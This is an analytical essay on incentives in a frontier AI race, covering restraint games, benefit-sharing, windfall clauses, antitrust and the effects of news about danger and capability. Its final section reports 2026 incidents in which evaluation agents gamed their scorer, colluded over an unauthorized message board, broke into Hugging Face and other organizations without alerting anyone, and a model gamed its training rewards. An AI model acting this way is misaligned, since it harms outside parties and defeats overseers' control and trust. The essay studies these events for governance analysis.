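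The same transfer works at any danger level unless catastrophe is certain, even if the winner pays only when no catastrophe occurs. Against a racing rival, restraint yields t(1 − q) − 10q and racing yields 4(1 − q) − 10q, so restraint is better whenever t exceeds 4. Against a restrained rival, danger only makes racing less attractive. Developers with such an agreement therefore don't need common knowledge of the danger, or any confidence in each other's restraint, to choose restraint themselves. Reassuring news doesn't give them a reason to race either. A smaller transfer still reduces the confidence each developer needs in the other's restraint. At q = 0.25, a transfer of 2 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.375.

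The developers may still find it hard to agree once they know who is ahead. Suppose the 4 that each gets from a safe race is an even chance of 8 or nothing. Before they know who would win, each prefers the 6 from mutual restraint. Once they know that A would win, A prefers 8 to 6 and rejects equal terms. But restraint gives the pair 12 in total and racing gives them only 8, so B could pay A 3 for restraint, leaving A with 9 and B with 3. At a danger level of 0.25, A would accept equal terms without payment, because even a race it was sure to win would be worth only 3.5.

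News about which developer is ahead can destroy all the insurance value of a benefit-sharing agreement. The developers would still gain from avoiding a wasteful or dangerous race, and the news mainly makes the terms of the agreement less equal.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much of the danger comes from competing for a prize. In its main scenario, three laboratories each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the probability falls to 12 percent. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the probability falls to 48.7 percent. In the model, this second change is equivalent to the three laboratories agreeing to pool half the prize and divide that half equally.

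The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The 75 percent figure comes from an illustrative scenario, and Gan set the effect of speed on winning so that the laboratories would race at the assumed pace. In a version where racing carries a 25 percent risk, removing the contest for the prize closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common speed rule, compared with 91 percent in the main scenario. Even when they share the prize, each laboratory still ignores most of the risk that its speed imposes on the others.

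### Windfall clauses

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Under it, AI developers would commit in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Any one company is unlikely to earn such profits, so its expected cost is low when it makes the promise.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of an AI race. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with disaster, on a scale from 0 to 1. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

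For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival, with enmity of 0.5, chooses safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Suppose the firms value each dollar of profit they donate at 70 percent of a dollar they keep. If both pledge to donate 68 percent of the prize, losing matters much less, and the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, and the laggard's from 0.2 to about 0.64.

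Bova and colleagues compare early clauses, which firms join before they know anyone's capabilities, with late clauses, which they join when all capabilities are public. Late clauses are often easier to agree on in this model, although Hirshleifer's argument might suggest the opposite. In the paper's standard case with two firms, firms will join an early clause that guarantees full safety if they value donations at roughly 60 percent or more of the profits they keep. For a late clause, 50 percent is enough unless the leader would have chosen full safety anyway. A late clause can also be made only as strong as the known capability gap requires, whereas an early one guarantees full safety only if firms pledge the entire prize. Early clauses do better when enmity is high, especially if there are many firms.

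The benefit-sharing clause in this model prevents disasters, and the leader wants to avoid them as much as anyone. The firms also care only about average payoffs, so they have no insurance to lose. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without a clause gains nothing from one and would refuse to join.

Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that a firm that learns it is ahead would often be better off without an early clause, although they infer that firms would have no incentive to leave one at that point. In the standard case, if both firms have pledged the entire prize and value donations at 70 percent of kept profits, the eventual leader would do better with no clause about 68 percent of the time. In most of these cases the leader would have been fully safe anyway, so its departure would not add to the danger, but the good causes would lose their money. An early clause therefore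 has to be binding even if the winner regrets signing it.

### Sharing equity, access and computing power

AI companies have recently offered to share their wealth with the public, but not with one another. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance themselves, against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

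None of this compensates a developer that holds back while its rival races. Developers could provide that compensation by owning shares in each other. In the two-developer game with no danger, each would need to own more than 40 percent of the other for restraint to be its best choice whatever the other did. A 5 percent stake would transfer only 0.5 from the lone winner's payoff of 10. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes opening AI companies to investors from around the world, and argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than a state project modeled on the Manhattan Project or CERN. Countries without a leading AI company could then gain from the success of companies in other countries.

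Companies could also share the models that would help them win. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that any laboratory using a new model internally must let researchers at rival laboratories use it too. A laboratory would then gain less by hurrying to build a model good at AI research, because its rivals could also use it. Sharing would also keep the race close, which preserves the uncertainty that makes insurance attractive. But according to the essay, the rule would probably speed up progress at first by bringing laggards back into the race, and coding models would still be worth building for the revenue. Regulators would also have to stop laboratories from giving rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurd price.

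Gan examines a more extreme version, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that it shares in full, so the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would see the published findings too.

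Benefit-sharing between states is meant to win other countries' cooperation rather than to insure the leading country against losing. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that distributing AI resources and technologies could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. Leading countries might agree because it would enlarge their market. A leading country still has reason to make such an offer when everyone knows who leads, although that knowledge may affect how much it has to offer.

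### Making the winner pay

An agreement changes behavior only if the developers expect the winner to honor it. In the two-developer game with no danger, the promised transfer multiplied by the probability of payment must exceed 4, so even if a lone winner promises all 10, the other developer must be more than 40 percent sure of being paid. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Shares transferred before the race are safer than a promise of cash afterward, though a government or a sufficiently powerful company could still seize them.

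States have no higher court to collect what they are owed under an agreement, but they can use trade to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal for an international organization that would certify whether countries met AI safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A country would then have something to lose by leaving the agreement, as long as it still needed the trade.

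Competition law is a more immediate problem for companies. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright and weigh the benefits of others against their harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a coordinated pause could easily look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. He sees a similar risk in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first and start assisting it. The commitment might be lawful as a decision by OpenAI alone, but carrying it out would require an agreement with the other project.

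Sharing profits is especially awkward under antitrust law because it works by making competitors less eager to win. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had pooled their profits, partly because pooling reduced their incentive to compete. A company could probably promise on its own to donate a windfall, but Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition protects early signers but makes the promise look more like an agreement between rivals.

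Felstead proposes that Congress allow restrictions on output when they address a demonstrated danger, under a time-limited process that others can review. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to assess a specific plan in advance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, avoids the hardest antitrust questions. According to Gan, it commits the companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and even its regular meetings on safety standards may raise concerns.

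### Developers that already think they are ahead

The best time to agree on equal terms may have passed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that a state's incentive to sign may depend heavily on that gap. A government that believes it is seven months ahead has little reason to accept an equal share of the benefits.

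Both developers may also think they are winning. If each developer in the prize example puts its own chance at 80 percent, each expects a utility of 8 without an agreement and rejects an equal split, which has a utility of 7.07. An equal split fails whenever both put their own chances above 71 percent. They would agree only to a smaller payment from the winner to the loser, and each would most prefer a payment of about 6 of the 100.

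Accurate public news could help in that situation. If an evaluation led both developers to believe their chances were equal, they would again want to split the prize. If it showed that one was certain to win, no split would be possible. News about capabilities can also speed up the race, whatever its effect on a sharing agreement.

Overconfident developers may support a public comparison of their models because each expects to come first, even if the comparison would end their chance of insuring each other. Hirshleifer gives a similar example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to make $90 by betting can't cover the cost alone, but several owners, each sure of having the fastest horse, may pay for the race together.

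### Prizes that nobody can divide

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize. Money is easy to divide, but military dominance or sole control of a superintelligent system is not. Two governments that each wanted sole control could not insure each other against losing by agreeing to split the prize, so news about who was ahead would not destroy any insurance. They could still gain by agreeing not to compete for control.

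Even when the prize is money, the value of insurance depends on who is deciding. An investor with equal stakes in both developers is already insured and barely cares which one wins. A founder who considers second place worthless may prefer to gamble. For example, someone who values each sum of money at its square would rate an even chance of 100 or nothing at 5,000, and a certain 50 at 2,500. The Hirshleifer effect matters most for a company that faces ruin if it loses, or a country that fears being left behind.

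### When does early news do more harm than good?

*The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee 2001) shows that better information makes everyone worse off when people share risks in competitive markets and their total demand for insurance is the same as if one person owned all the wealth. The two developers in the prize example meet this condition because they agree about the odds and both value money by its square root. The total is 100 whoever wins, so a single owner would be indifferent to the news, and an economist who looked only at the total would miss the loss to both developers.

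News can also improve decisions. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, weigh this "Blackwell effect" against the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose the prize of 100 exists only if the developers use the right one of two safety methods, and an evaluation reveals both which method is right and who will win. Without the evaluation, they choose the right method with probability r.

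| When the developers see the evaluation | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|
| Never, but they agree to share equally | 7.07r |
| Before they can agree to share | 5 |
| After they agree to share equally | 7.07 |

If the developers would otherwise have to guess which method is right, r is 0.5 and their expected payoff without the evaluation is about 3.5. They are then better off seeing the evaluation, even before they can sign a benefit-sharing agreement. Seeing it early leaves them worse off only if they would have chosen the right method more than 71 percent of the time without it.

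Whether better information helps also depends on which contracts people can trade. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) shows that better information may help or hurt when people can trade only simple futures, which promise delivery whatever happens, but almost always helps when they can also trade options. AI developers have no such market and would have to negotiate each payment themselves.

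Developers would also need some information before they could write a contract. A promise that a lone racer will pay requires a definition of racing, a way to detect it and a way to measure the winner's gains. Research on how to measure computing power or test for dangerous capabilities could supply these without revealing who is ahead. Publishing each company's test scores would reveal who is ahead, and could deprive the developers of the insurance the contract was meant to provide.

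## When does evidence of danger speed up an AI race?

Evidence of danger often shows who is ahead, as test scores can. When a model breaks into a well-defended network during a safety test, its developer learns that the model is hard to contain and that anyone who controlled it could break into other networks. A rival that hears about the test may become both more afraid of racing and more eager to win.

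Bomb designers have had the same experience. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that an early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had thought part of the fuel was almost inert. They learned that they couldn't trust their calculations and that they had a more powerful bomb than they had thought.

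### Two effects of one finding

Suppose both developers in the two-developer game are holding back at a danger level of 0.25, and then a finding raises that level to 0.3. If the finding reveals nothing else, a lone racer's expected payoff drops from 5 to 4, further below the 6 from mutual restraint. Each developer also needs less confidence that the other will hold back, 58 percent instead of 75 percent.

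Now suppose the same finding also shows that the system would be more powerful than anyone had thought, which raises a lone racer's prize from 10 to 14. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 14 − 0.3 × 10 = 6.8, and racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers race, so each one's expected payoff falls from 6 under restraint to −0.2, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Reassuring news can end restraint by lowering the danger, but in this case restraint ends even though the news is bad.

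With a prize of P, restraint can be stable only if the danger exceeds (P − 6)/(P + 10). This threshold is 0.2 for a prize of 10 and 1/3 for a prize of 14. A finding can therefore raise the danger and, by raising the prize, also raise the danger required for restraint. Its effect depends on which rises more. At a danger of 0.3, any prize above about 12.9 brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual restraint can survive some news about capability. If the more powerful system were also worth 40 percent more to developers that built it slowly together, mutual restraint would be worth 8.4, still more than 6.8. A model that is good at designing medicines keeps most of its value if both developers take longer to build it, but a model that can disable an enemy's defenses is worth far more to a developer that has it alone. A frightening demonstration of hacking skill is therefore especially likely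 to speed up a race. Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, which also gives a competitor a reason to want to get there first.

A larger prize can also attract money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They identify a market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If an alarming demonstration impressed investors, their money could therefore speed up the race even if no developer became less careful.

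### What rivals know about one another

Developers can also learn from evidence of danger where they stand in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds a race model and uses it to examine whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause to this model.

As in that version, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level s is its chance of avoiding disaster. Here, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − η, where η is the teams' enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. The safety level depends on what the teams know.

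- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth ηs more than losing to a successful rival. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(nη).
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** Strong teams expect to win and can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble. The balance is at s = x/(nη − η + 1).
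- **Everyone knows every capability.** Only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − η)s. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than Δ/η.

In each case, safety can't go above 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

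| What the teams know | η = 1, µ = 2 | η = 1, µ = 4 | η = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 8% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 42% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. If they already know their own, learning their rivals' increases the danger when enmity is high and capability matters much more than cutting corners, but can reduce it when enmity and the relative importance of capability are both low. When teams know only their own capabilities, the danger comes from races in which every team is weak, because a strong team would win and be careful. When they know everyone's, two strong teams that are evenly matched will cut corners too.

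Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A dangerous demonstration that works removes some of that ignorance. The developer learns that its approach is succeeding, and if it publishes the result, its rivals learn how close the race is.

### When small leads decide the race

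The team with the best score always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. They study two states and call capability minus safety a state's performance, k. The first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20.

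The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are equally capable. A state that cuts its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth ηs more than losing, where η is enmity and s is safety. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = 2/(ηm). If enmity is 1, both states choose full safety when m is 2, half safety when m is 4, and a safety level of 0.1 when m is 20.

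Solving the model for a known gap in capability of 0.5, again with enmity of 1, gives these risks:

| Decisiveness m | Disaster risk, equal states | Disaster risk, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% |

News that two rivals are level is therefore very dangerous when small leads decide the race, and harmless when luck matters enough. At the lowest decisiveness in the table, a gap between them creates the risk, because the state behind cuts its safety to about 0.78 while the leader stays at 1.

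Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. When µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only if decisiveness is above 6. Below that level, states in a known close race have much less reason to cut corners. When capabilities are secret, the risk comes mainly from states that know they are weak, and these states become more careful only slowly as luck matters more.

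Secrecy may do little to reduce risk even in an extremely decisive race. If the best performer always wins, and µ and enmity have the same values as before, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

In both models so far, only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's tests are just as dangerous, each state's caution puts only itself at a disadvantage, while its rival shares the benefit. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states that had chosen less than full safety would then cut it by another 45 percent.

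Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as progress becomes more predictable, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long a bomb would take, and the government greatly increased spending. A finding that more computing power reliably produces more dangerous models could have a similar effect, because developers would know what they need to do to get ahead.

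Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical cases illustrate the theory but don't really test it. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had proved their lead. But Sputnik, also launched in October 1957, proved Soviet ability and sped up the American satellite program. They attribute this to the small gap between the two programs. A simpler explanation for both cases is that a government speeds up when its rival seems to be ahead.

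Hostility between rivals also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work shows that a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

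### Bad news and trust in one's own safety

News of danger can also speed up a race without revealing anything about capability. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from the result that a catastrophe hitting both the leader and the follower does not deter either from racing.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, it is safe with probability 0.8, and a catastrophe is a loss of 10 for everyone. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will do better by going first if the prize is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. But deployment has a positive expected return only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75. If the prize is worth between 1.25 and 3.75, states race even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

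If new evidence doubles the estimated harm from a catastrophe to 20, the upper limit rises to 6.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25. The states race for the same prizes as before, but fewer of those prizes justify racing. Evidence that a catastrophe is more likely makes the states slightly less willing to race, because it also lowers their chance of collecting the prize. If the probability of safety falls to 0.7, the lower limit rises to 1.43.

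The result changes if each state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. By its estimate, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, this reduction is worth 0.5, and the state will deploy for any prize above 0.625. If the loss is 20, it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. The worse the state expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it wants to deploy, to protect everyone from its rival's AGI.

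Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all used versions of the argument. It is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because people who sincerely fear AI find it the most persuasive. But if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is mistaken.

The argument also assumes that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. In the two-developer game, suppose each developer puts the danger at 0.25 if it races alone, 0.35 if its rival races alone and 0.3 if both race. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but each developer needs to be 77 percent confident that the other will hold back before holding back itself, compared with 58 percent if the danger were 0.3 in every case.

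Whether evidence of danger speeds up a race depends partly on whose methods look unsafe. A report that exposes a flaw in one laboratory's safeguards gives its rivals another reason to get ahead. A report showing that every laboratory's safeguards fail in the same way weakens each one's claim to be the safer winner.

Tan expects monitoring of rivals to help at first and do harm later. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. But if the rival learns that the leader is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

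### The most reckless competitor

In Polborn's model, it may make no difference that some developers take a warning more seriously than others. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make it more useful in the contest for a prize. If the player with the loosest restrictions goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is stricter than the loosest one therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in every equilibrium of the kind Polborn studies, all players choose the same restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines how strict those restrictions can be.

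Suppose there are two players, and a catastrophe costs each of them 1. Let w be the value of winning to the more eager player and α the advantage that looser restrictions give. In Polborn's example, where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the lowest risk possible in equilibrium is

1 / [1 + 4(1 + w/2)/(αw)],

unless the technology's maximum risk is lower. If w is 0.1, so that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, the risk is 6.7 percent when α is 3 and 41.7 percent when it is 30. If news of a more powerful technology persuades just one player that winning is worth 0.2, the first figure rises to 12 percent. The other player loosens its restrictions too, although it values winning no more than before.

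The players in Polborn's model agree about the danger and differ only in how much they want to win. A player that dismissed the warnings would affect the race in much the same way as one that wanted to win more.

The models differ on whether extra competitors increase the risk. In Polborn's model, going from two players to five lowers the risk from 6.7 to 4.5 percent, because a player who loosens restrictions slightly is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms increases the danger.

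The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to judge a rival's recklessness. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking a bomb that might ignite the oceans, though he later accepted a risk of about three in a million. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, similar fears contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. Both sides had heard similar warnings, and the Americans kept racing against a rival that had largely dropped out. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information about the rival might have slowed this race.

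### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them and analyzed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

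The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each player could see the other's past choices, risk and position.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. Participants' odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it.

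The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only after adjusting for the player's first choice. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafe development, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to take risks. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences found no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

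The rules also made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, two players who always chose safe development would each get 59 points. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect close rivals to be most reckless in this kind of decisive race.

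The experiment therefore supports the idea that unsafe behavior spreads between rivals. It is less informative about warnings, because the players knew the risks from the start and received no new evidence during the game. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real AI race, a developer can also harm its rivals and the public, so self-interest gives it even less reason to be careful.

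### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

The American government first responded to the company heads' call for a slowdown by talking about winning the race. On September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, President Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things he said wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, saying that China would overtake the United States and that rushing to regulate would lose the race. The next day Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

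Trump accepted that the prize was enormous but rejected the danger. In the two-developer game, a developer who puts the prize at 14 and the danger at 0.1 expects 11.6 from racing alone, far more than the 6 from restraint. Even if he were convinced that the danger was 0.3, he would still expect 6.8 from racing alone. So a warning that stresses how powerful AI is about to become may not persuade such a listener to hold back, even if he believes all of it.

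His remarks also fit the models in which a leader with a small lead is afraid to be careful. The experiment's result about falling behind applies less directly, because the United States was ahead and Trump and Johnson described a fear that others would catch up.

None of this shows that the warnings sped anything up. Trump answered within a day, so he was probably restating a view he already held, and wanting to keep a lead is different from deciding to extend it. Evidence of acceleration would be a change in spending, chip orders or training schedules that wouldn't have happened without the warnings. NPR's report describes a refusal to slow down but no such change, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added some safety controls that month.

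The refusal has other explanations. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the companies feared being held liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also told them, "I don't see what you see in the lab". An official who distrusts the people warning him and hasn't seen their evidence may not change his estimate of the danger. The heads of three rival companies had read the same essay and endorsed a slowdown, so the essay alone can't explain why the White House rejected one.

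China's reaction is also hard to interpret. Garekar writes that China is pursuing its own approach to AI governance, and the *Qiushi* essay in November suggests some real concern within the Party. But Chinese criticism of the idea of an AI race is weak evidence of restraint, because a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down. It therefore has reason to object to racing regardless of what it believes about the danger or what its own companies are doing.

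Statements about winning can still affect the race, even if the speaker would have made them without any warning of danger. Trump made his in public, so Chinese officials know what he said and know that Americans expect them to have heard it. At a danger level of 0.3, a Chinese developer willing to hold back would need to be 58 percent confident that the Americans would too. That confidence is harder to reach when the American president says that whoever wins AI wins.

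## Does a visible accident do what evidence inside a laboratory cannot?

David Sacks complained that he couldn't see what the companies saw in the lab. His complaint applies to most evidence of AI danger. Companies run their safety tests in private and choose what to publish, so outsiders have to trust their reports. An accident that harms another company is harder to keep private. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less than two months later, the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed slower progress.

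A warning shot is a visible accident or near miss that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a narrower definition that requires a global catastrophe. It also lists a "fire alarm", which creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. The July incident hurt nobody, so by those definitions it could only have been a fire alarm.

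### The Hugging Face incident

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. The agents were not meant to have contact with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research.

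Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack gained them nothing. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

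The investigation covered only July 7 to 13, which left out a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts.

### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
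|---|---|---|
| April | A Claude model breaks into a real organization's systems during a test | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | OpenAI agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
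| July 21 | OpenAI says its models did it | The public |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts searching its own test records | Anthropic |
| July 30 | Anthropic reveals three break-ins | The public |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns about AI | The public |
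| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace | The public |

OpenAI had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced the June alert to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling this response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. In the two-developer game, a developer is assumed to know what its own tests have shown, but at OpenAI the people who had seen the warning signs were not the ones who could have acted on them.

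Private evidence changed Anthropic's behavior before any public accident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of a model's training in February because the model had begun gaming its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

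But caution of this kind does little to reassure a rival. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. A competitor would have noticed this change more easily than three lost days of training.

Anthropic also had evidence that it didn't know about. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched 141,006 test runs and within a day identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. An accident can harm outsiders and go unnoticed, and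 these three became public only because OpenAI's disclosure of its own accident prompted Anthropic to search.

### Seeing an accident and knowing that others saw it

Evidence can be public without being common knowledge. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that Anthropic had reported a model escaping its test environment in April, deep inside a 244-page document. Specialists at rival companies may well have read it, but none of them could assume that their own chief executive had, let alone a competitor's.

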